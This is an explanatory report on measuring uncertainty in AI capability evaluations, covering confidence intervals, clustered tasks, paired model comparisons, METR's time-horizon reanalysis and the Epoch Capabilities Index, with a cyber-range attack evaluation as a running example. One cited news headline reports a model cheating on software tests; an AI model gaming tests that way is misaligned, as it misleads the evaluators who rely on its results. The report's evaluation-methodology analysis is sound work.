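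The most important result for safety is that the model can complete the attack under AISI's conditions, and a single completed run shows this without any comparison. Those conditions were a budget of 100 million tokens, network access from the start, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself. Even if the success rate were 11%, the low end of the April interval, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

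All these intervals apply only to further runs on one simulated network. For a claim about company networks in general, the sample size is one, or two if Cooling Tower is included, because repeating a run ten times doesn't add another network.

A hurried reader could also mistake the shaded bands on AISI's chart of steps completed for confidence intervals. The band around each model's line shows the range from its worst run to its best, as AISI states in the caption. Adding runs tends to narrow a confidence interval, but it can only widen this range or leave it unchanged. Several models on the chart have fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that, so their bands may shrink beyond that point even though there is less evidence.

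### More runs or more tasks

Evaluators with a fixed budget can run each task several times or write more tasks. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (V_tasks + V_luck/K)/n

Here n is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task, V_tasks reflects how much the model's chance of success differs between tasks, and V_luck reflects how much its results vary on the same task. Extra runs reduce only the luck. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes V_tasks 1/12 and V_luck 1/6. The standard errors are then:

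| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 |

Running 100 tasks four times each is only as precise as running 200 tasks once. An evaluator who mistakenly treated those 400 results as independent would report a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 3.5. But new tasks often cost much more than new runs, so repeating tasks can still be the better use of money until random variation between runs of the same task is a small part of the total error.

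AISI's narrow cyber suite has only six tasks estimated to take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. More runs of the same tasks would add almost no information. If the six are a fair sample of long cyber tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the share the model can solve is 61% to 100%.

Miller advises against trying to remove the luck by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature. For example, on a set of true-or-false questions, the model's probability of answering correctly might vary evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each question becomes a certain pass or a certain fail. V_luck falls to zero, but V_tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for one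 run at the normal temperature, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

### Tasks that come in groups

Suppose the developer's 100 servers consist of ten versions each of ten software packages. A model that knows a package well may break into all ten versions, so the results aren't independent and the usual formula gives too narrow an interval. The correction is the design effect, a standard tool in survey sampling:

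design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between results from the same group. ρ is 0 if the grouping makes no difference and 1 if every task in a group has the same result. The corrected standard error is the original multiplied by the square root of the design effect. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect for the servers would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the margin on the 62% score would grow from 9.5 points to 15.9. The 100 servers would give about as much precision as 36 independent ones.

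The correction can be large. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage. On another reading test, RACE-H, the difference was only about 10%.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the formula against real results. One benchmark it used, GSM-Symbolic, has school mathematics templates, each with many variants that change details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the set had ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

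Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from questions he left out of the check. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, and its square root is 2.77. Multiplying the ordinary standard error of about 3.4 points by 2.77 gives 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 he measured.

The groups in SWE-bench Verified are the Python projects that the issues come from, and there ρ was only about 0.037. Even a ρ this small matters when the groups are big, since forty tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random. A test with few groups can't provide a reliable estimate of ρ from its own results, but Qiu could estimate ρ for SWE-bench from the public results of ten earlier systems, and three were nearly enough. When all forty tasks came from one project, intervals made by resampling whole projects never contained the true score, while intervals widened using the ρ from earlier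 systems contained it about 95% of the time.

His values of ρ may not apply to frontier models. The GSM-Symbolic results come from one small mathematics model, and on SWE-bench ρ varied about tenfold between systems. An evaluator can use one of these values for planning and then check it against the new model's results.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 74% on the same 200 questions. Their standard errors are 3.24 and 3.10 points. If the models had answered separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.24² + 3.10²) = 4.49 points, and the margin would be 8.8 points.

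But some questions are hard for both models and some are easy for both. A comparison question by question cancels much of this shared variation. Miller gives the formula

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results on each question. With r = 0.6, the standard error falls to 2.84 and the margin to 5.6 points. The difference is 4 points, so the paired interval runs from −1.6 to 9.6, and even this doesn't establish that B is better.

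With this correlation, the models would both be right or both be wrong on about 168 questions. B alone would solve about 20 of the other 32, and A alone about 12. Only those 32 questions help to decide which model is better, and 32 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than a fifth of the time.

With the same scores and correlation, a 4-point gap would just reach significance at about 390 questions with pairing, or about 970 without it. An evaluator planning a new test needs more than 390, because the observed gap might by chance be smaller than the true one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point gap, the test would need about 790 questions. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap requires 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. Tests of long, dangerous tasks usually have far fewer.

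*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the two models' intervals don't overlap. This rule is simple but very strict. In the example, it requires a gap of more than 12.4 points, compared with 8.8 for the unpaired test and 5.6 for the paired one. A safety evaluation that used it could easily miss a real rise in a dangerous ability. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package for AI evaluations, has the better default of reporting an interval on the paired difference.

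A paired comparison requires both models' results for each question, which outsiders often don't have. Miller asks developers to publish the score differences between models, their standard errors and the correlations. Without these, a reader comparing two system cards has to use the wider, unpaired margin of error.

### The dispute over small samples

Bowyer and colleagues object to Miller's reliance on the central limit theorem (CLT). In their main simulation, they chose 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100% and generated 200 test results for each rate at each of several test sizes. They then counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the CLT-based intervals did so 92.5% of the time, and they fell much further short of 95% on smaller tests. Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals did well at every size.

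For a single score, there is little reason to use anything but the better intervals. Bowyer and colleagues argue that they are just as easy to calculate, and that nobody knows in advance how many questions a given test needs for the CLT to be adequate. The usual formula is not far off, though. Its coverage with 100 independent questions is 92.5%, and that average includes the extreme rates, where the formula is worst. Miller also claims the CLT only for large numbers of questions.

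Choosing a method is harder when questions come in groups or when two models answer the same questions. In the simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favoured this method, which assumed the same statistical model that had generated the data. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated their experiments with mismatched assumptions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

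Luettgau and colleagues want evaluators to go further and fit one hierarchical model to the results from several AI models, with runs grouped by task and tasks grouped by subject area. The estimate for each area then also uses results from the other areas. If an AI model solves all five tasks in one area and about 60% elsewhere, its estimate for that area will be between 60% and 100%, and closer to 60% if the areas generally resemble each other. This makes fuller use of small samples, which matters when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

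AISI's summary of *HiBayES* describes a comparison of two AI models in which the differences were significant under ordinary t-tests but not meaningful under the hierarchical model. The choice of method can therefore change the conclusion, but the comparison doesn't show which conclusion was right, because nobody knows the AI models' true abilities on real benchmarks.

NIST's generalized linear mixed models use a similar layered structure. In tests covering 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, the method gave about the same scores as simple averages, but with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. NIST acknowledges that the narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

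Borrowing between areas is a particular problem in safety work because it can understate a dangerous skill. If an AI model is far better at that skill than at everything else, a hierarchical model will pull the skill's estimate towards the rest, most strongly when few tasks test it. Evaluators who use a hierarchical model should therefore report the raw counts beside its estimates.

The statistics package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points, so AISI's ten runs would get no interval. An interval of 11% to 60% seems more useful than none, because it shows readers how imprecise the 30% score is.

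### How often reports leave out the error bar

Luettgau and colleagues write that most evaluation reports give no measure of uncertainty, and *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), a post about the statistician's views, makes the same complaint about system cards. Neither source provides a count. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on the fairness of hiring tools and found that 75% of the time, results came without any estimate of variability. Their figure covers academic work on hiring, so it doesn't show how often system cards or dangerous-capability tests omit such estimates.

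In their STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report uncertainty measures and the number of runs. Developers may already have this information. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in the post about Gelman, said the company measures error bars internally. He blamed their absence from publications on bad convention, laziness and the need to write for a worldwide audience.

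Sanders also pointed out that a test with three topics, 150 questions, ten answers per question and one trained model has no obvious sample size, so a bare "±4" could mean several things. One more sentence is enough to resolve the ambiguity. The hypothetical developer could write, "62 of 100 servers, one run each; 95% Wilson interval 52% to 71%, treating the servers as independent draws from similar ones."

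## How modelling choices move METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon shows how much a published confidence interval can leave out. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. Later that month, it published a reanalysis of how other reasonable modelling choices would have changed its results. Much of the reanalysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest estimated 50% horizon of any model, at 11 hours 59 minutes (95% confidence interval: 5 to 66 hours).

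### From passes and failures to hours

METR starts with 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. They belong to about 80 families of similar tasks.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a task, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people finish in 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, while the ordinary mean is 2.5. If nobody has tried the task or nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates the length instead.

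The AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's probability of success on a task that takes a person time t. If t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task in a family of n has a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

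The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6. Then (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, and 0.099 × 12 hours is about 71 minutes. The whole curve with these values looks like this:

| Human time for the task | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
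| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, so the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its horizon. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

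METR calculates the 95% interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, which imitates repeating the test by resampling the results. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task, and fits the curve again to get a new estimate of h. After many rounds, METR discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the estimates, and the remaining range is the interval.

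Every round uses the same type of curve, the same human times and the same scoring rule. An error in any of these can shift all the estimates together without widening the interval.

### The March 2026 reanalysis

The mistake that METR corrected was a penalty on large values of β. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to keep fitted parameters from becoming extreme. Here it made all the curves slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models. Most tasks are much shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results on those tasks fix the upper part of the curve, and the slope, β, determines where it reaches 50%. A curve that passes through 82% at one hour reaches 50% at about 8.4 hours if β is 0.7, 12 hours if β is 0.6, and nearly 20 hours if β is 0.5.

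A few failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the fitted curve and lengthen the 50% horizon, because the fitting procedure heavily penalises a curve for outcomes to which it gives a low probability. If the curve puts success at 99.9%, a failure lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as it would at even odds. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

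This is an awkward property for a measure of ability, and METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. One caps the probability of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional mistakes. Another replaces the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly, and others fit most of the curve's shape from the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

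METR then tested how well each method predicted a model's success on one family of tasks after fitting the curve to the others, repeating this for each family. The best method was a logistic curve with the same slope, β, for every model. For Opus 4.6, this gives a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published estimate. METR's public changelog lists the regularisation fix but no switch to a shared slope.

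The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. The prompts and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Excluding those tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, five AI research tasks in which the model tries to optimise a result, such as a program's speed. Opus 4.6 always passed one task that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had never passed, and it did far better than Opus 4.5 on three others. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks of its own and found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR concludes that the model is probably just good at this kind of work. If so, the scores are legitimate, but a handful of tasks still account for almost five hours of a 12-hour estimate.

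Human task times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the noise, and under METR's noise model, 80% of such averages are within a factor of about 1.65.

Noise in the recorded task times tends to raise the 50% horizon of the strongest models. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, because an overestimate helps put a task in that group. If a model passes a task recorded as 24 hours that really takes 10, its fitted horizon will be too long. Noise tends to lower the 80% horizon, because some long tasks are recorded as short, and models fail them in the range where they should be reliable.

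METR can't remove the noise, so it used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). It added more noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve, and measured how the horizon changed as the noise grew. It then extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, adding as much noise as the data already contained raised the fitted horizon by about 57% on average. Dividing 11 hours 59 minutes by 1.57 gives the adjusted estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes. Across individual simulations, though, the increase ranged from zero to 150%, and METR warns readers not to put much weight on the result. A simpler check, which capped every task length at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

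The table shows how these choices affect Opus 4.6. Some figures are approximate because they come from METR's rounded percentages.

| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Published method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
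| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

All the 50% estimates are inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, although the last is close to its lower end. Three other curves fitted to the private tasks and adjusted for noise give estimates between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. METR concludes that reasonable modelling choices generally produce estimates within the intervals, which are very wide.

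A bias shifts the interval as well as the point estimate. If noisy task lengths inflate both by the amount SIMEX suggests, the corrected interval would run from about 3 to 42 hours. The published interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty.

The reanalysis points to a horizon below 12 hours, but at least one choice that METR didn't test would raise the estimate. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person longer than six hours, so ignoring the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that including failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. That would raise the shared-slope estimate from 8 hours 20 minutes to between 10 hours 40 minutes and 12 hours 15 minutes, roughly METR's original 12 hours.

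The two adjustments may not combine as simply as this calculation assumes. METR also left out the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. Still, the calculation shows that adding up only the corrections METR tested would be misleading.

### Why the tasks matter more than the curve

METR considers the task distribution the main source of uncertainty. Its tasks, about 230 in total, range from one second to more than 20 hours, so few are of any particular length, and they vary in subject and messiness. If the tasks of around ten hours happen to suit a model, its horizon rises. The bootstrap includes this uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in either direction.

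When METR moved from its original task suite to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while its estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though the models themselves had not changed. METR also switched to a new harness, but in its comparisons, this accounted for only a small part of the changes.

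The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals, as they should, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so this is a weaker check than an entirely new suite would have been.

Intervals widen as models approach saturation because there are too few long tasks. On the curve for Opus 4.6, a small error in the success rate produces a large error in hours. If the model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, and β stayed at 0.6, its horizon would be almost 24 hours. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. Even if they were independent, the standard error of a success rate near 50% on those tasks would be 9 percentage points. The shorter tasks also help determine the curve, but only if its assumed shape is right.

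Beyond that, there is very little data. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that just five tasks are 16 hours or longer, and none is over 30 hours. Some rounds of the bootstrap will leave out most of the long tasks that a model failed, and the fitted horizon can then land far beyond any task in the suite. The upper limit of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on extending the curve into a range where METR has no results. METR's public page warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. (Choices about scoring can do even more damage there, as they did to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.)

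Adding more long tasks helps narrow the uncertainty interval. Time Horizon 1.1 has about twice as many tasks of 8 hours or more as the original suite. For Claude Opus 4.5, the point estimate rose only from 289 to 320 minutes, but the upper end of the interval fell from about 21 hours to 12.

People completed only 5 of these 31 long tasks under timed conditions, though, and METR estimated the lengths of the other 26. If all the recorded times were twice the true ones, every model's horizon would double, but the slope of METR's trend line would stay the same. If only the longest tasks had inflated times, the newest models' horizons would increase the most, and progress would appear faster than it was. In a post on the method's limitations, one of the original METR paper's main authors credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that such an error could have led METR to misjudge how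 much progress accelerated in 2025.

### Outside criticism and METR's answers

Intervals this wide make it hard to rank models or to tell one path of progress from another. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee argues that the data can't show whether the apparent sudden acceleration on METR's chart was real or a statistical artefact. METR's staff don't really dispute this. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

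The limitations post says its author has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5, then estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Comparing two models task by task would give a somewhat narrower interval for the ratio of their horizons, but readers can't work out that interval from the published ones because METR bootstraps each model separately.

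Two Berkeley statisticians object to the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 models. They replaced the straight line in log time with a flexible curve, f, which they estimated from the data:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each model has its own ability, α, but all models share β and f. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each model, which probably gave the fit too much freedom for so few tasks.

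The shared curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For the models in the data, a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects how to read the older part of METR's chart, where most of the rise from GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) to OpenAI's o1 (about 40 minutes) lies in the flat region.

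Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted success on held-out data better than METR's, as measured by scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. They also confirmed that a shared slope improves on METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures. They don't dispute the exponential growth in the estimates. For the latest models, whose horizons are far beyond 30 minutes, the more important unknown is whether the line stays straight for tasks longer than those in the suite. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of human time against difficulty for AI beside any new set of horizons, which would help readers judge this.

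Nathan Witkin makes a more sweeping criticism in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too few people and drew them from its own peers, which biased the sample. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace a large share of knowledge workers.

METR's public page partly supports his point about the sample. Most of the people METR timed had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. METR adds in its limitations post that the best engineers would be faster, and that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than 25%.

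ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that this affects the length of the time horizons much more than their trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. He couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. That would make long tasks look too short, so METR would be underestimating the newest models and the pace of progress. His reanalysis is a blog post, and AI wrote practically all of its code, so it deserves less confidence than a reviewed paper, though others can check the public code.

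Witkin's complaint about unrealistic tasks is harder to answer with statistics. METR acknowledged in its original paper that its tasks involve no other people or AI agents, rarely punish mistakes and need automatic scoring, all of which tend to make them easier than real work. METR has since found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks the result. Horizons also vary by field, and in METR's follow-up work they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

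METR therefore agrees that a model with an 8-hour horizon can't do a professional's ordinary 8-hour day. METR's tasks are closer to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in that time without knowing the project. Witkin is right that the chart can't support claims about jobs in general, but "almost nothing" is too strong for safety evaluation. Some of the most worrying uses of AI resemble METR's tasks more than ordinary office work does. Breaking into a server, for example, is also a task whose success an attacker can check.

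The higher standard of reliability that some critics want would be hard to measure. METR estimates in its post that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same h and β as the 50% horizon, so it isn't really a separate measurement. If a model improves only on very long tasks, h might rise from 12 to 18 hours while β falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The 80% horizon would then drop from 71 to 68 minutes, even though the model had not got worse at any task. METR's author would prefer a more flexible curve for calculating the 80% horizon, but says the suite has too few tasks to fit one well.

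### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite, TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also covers modelling of an index called MCI, and includes robustness checks and appendices on human baselines and time-horizon diagnostics. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's coverage, the added tasks are more open-ended than those in the original suite and, by METR's estimates, take people far longer.

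Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that the length of tasks frontier models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

A working week is about 40 hours, which is longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1, so the old suite could have produced a horizon that long only by extrapolation. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, the 80% horizon is about 4 hours when β is 0.6 and 10 hours when β is 1. The number of new long tasks that people completed under timed conditions matters too, because a suite that relies on estimated lengths for its longest tasks would have the same weakness as the old one.

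The doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly shorter than the four months that press accounts give for the earlier chart. At 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, and at four months they grow eightfold. The difference is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because the previous change of suite alone shortened METR's estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The effect of changing suites also means that a fair comparison between Opus 4.6's 12 hours on the old suite and Astra's working week on the new one would need both models' results on the same tasks.

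METR also tested work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two researchers may disagree about whether an evaluation is useful, so a report on such tasks should state how often the scorers agreed.

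The weak results fit a concern that METR's author had raised in the limitations post. Developers can train a model on any kind of task that a program can grade, so automatically graded tests tend to overestimate performance on real work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the coverage, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Results from inside companies also suggest that models fall short on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026.

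## Combining several evaluations into one judgement

A report on how far AI can automate research has to consider both the working-week time horizon on METR's new suite and OpenAI's weaker results on real research tasks.

Evaluators can combine results into a capability index or a reasoned judgement. A capability index is a single number per model, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. In a reasoned judgement, people weigh different kinds of evidence and explain the weights. Anyone with the same scores can recalculate an index, but it can't include evidence such as an interview or a spending record. A judgement can, though readers then depend more on the people who made it.

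### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method that Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers are among the authors. The method predicts each score from three quantities:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model half a unit more capable should score 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 2 and 95% on one with a slope of 6. A steep slope means that the tasks are about equally hard, so models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range of capability.

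Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. That is less than a fifth of the possible pairs, and many models have no benchmark in common. The method compares them through other models. Suppose that Old has a score only on an easy benchmark, New has one only on a hard benchmark, and Middle has both. To keep the sums simple, both slopes are 1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
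|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | no score |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | no score | 50% |

The inverse of σ converts 73% and 88% to 1 and 2, so Middle is one unit above Old. It converts 27% and 50% to −1 and 0, so New is one unit above Middle and therefore two above Old.

The comparison is most vulnerable to errors in Middle's scores. If a poor harness cut Middle's score on the hard benchmark from 50% to 27%, New is really level with Middle and only one unit above Old, so one bad score has doubled the estimated distance between New and Old. Ho and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, but many of their scores come from outside sources that didn't use the same harness for every model.

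The equation doesn't fix the scale by itself. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore set the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. The published ECI uses the same approach with a different scale.

A model that scores 2.6 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 1.3, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Differences between scores are more meaningful. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them. We can also say that capability rose twice as fast in one year as in another, though this depends on the assumed S-shape. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

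Ho and colleagues also translated capability into METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, the formula gives about three hours, between METR's estimates on its first two suites (138 and 214 minutes). The formula was fitted to about 60% of the models and tested on the others, where its R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) was 0.85. The median R² among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few.

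Almost every model scores near zero on the newest and hardest benchmarks. Those scores are on the flat part of the curve, so they give little information about how much better a model would have to be to do well. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Their error bars show how far one estimate can move before the fit gets 5% worse, and are not 95% confidence intervals.

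### What one number hides

An index describes a model well if the model is about equally good at everything. Suppose a model performs at a level of 2.2 on nine benchmarks and 3.0 on the tenth, which tests cyberattacks. If all ten count equally, its index is about 2.28. On a cyber benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 3, the index predicts a score of 34%, but the model would score 82%. A safety team that looked only at the index would miss the model's skill at cyberattacks, the ability it most needed to find.

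Gaps between predicted and actual scores can show where a model is stronger or weaker than its combined index suggests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind for work with images. Evaluators should publish these gaps beside the index, at least for every dangerous field.

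In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Claude Mythos Preview is very good at coding compared with its predecessors, but points out that it wasn't far off the trend on the ECI. It is fair of him to take this as a reason for calm about general intelligence. But the ECI result offers no reassurance about cybersecurity, because Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulated network attack.

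Any single measure can miss gains in capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The gains between them came almost entirely from later stages of training, which perplexity leaves out. Perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several.

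### Why six benchmarks can count as one

Reports often support a conclusion by pointing out that several benchmarks agree. How much this adds depends on whether the benchmarks are likely to be wrong in the same way. A benchmark's error, for this purpose, is the gap between the ability it indicates and the ability that the report makes a claim about. If n benchmarks have equally large errors, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, they carry as much information as

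n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent benchmarks. This is the design effect again, with benchmarks in place of servers. For six benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2.

If each benchmark has a typical error of 10 points, averaging six with independent errors reduces the error to 4.1 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging six reduces it only to 9.1 points, and averaging a thousand would reduce it only to 8.9. Two benchmarks with an error correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, more than the 1.2 for six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8.

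Correlated errors can greatly reduce the combined weight of several results. Suppose that each result alone would triple the odds that a model has crossed a threshold. Six independent results would multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729. If their errors follow a bell curve with correlation 0.8, six equal results would multiply the odds by only 3^1.2, or about 3.7.

Several things make errors correlate:

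- **Similar tasks.** Most benchmarks use self-contained problems that a program can grade. If models are worse at messier work, all these benchmarks will overstate their ability at it.
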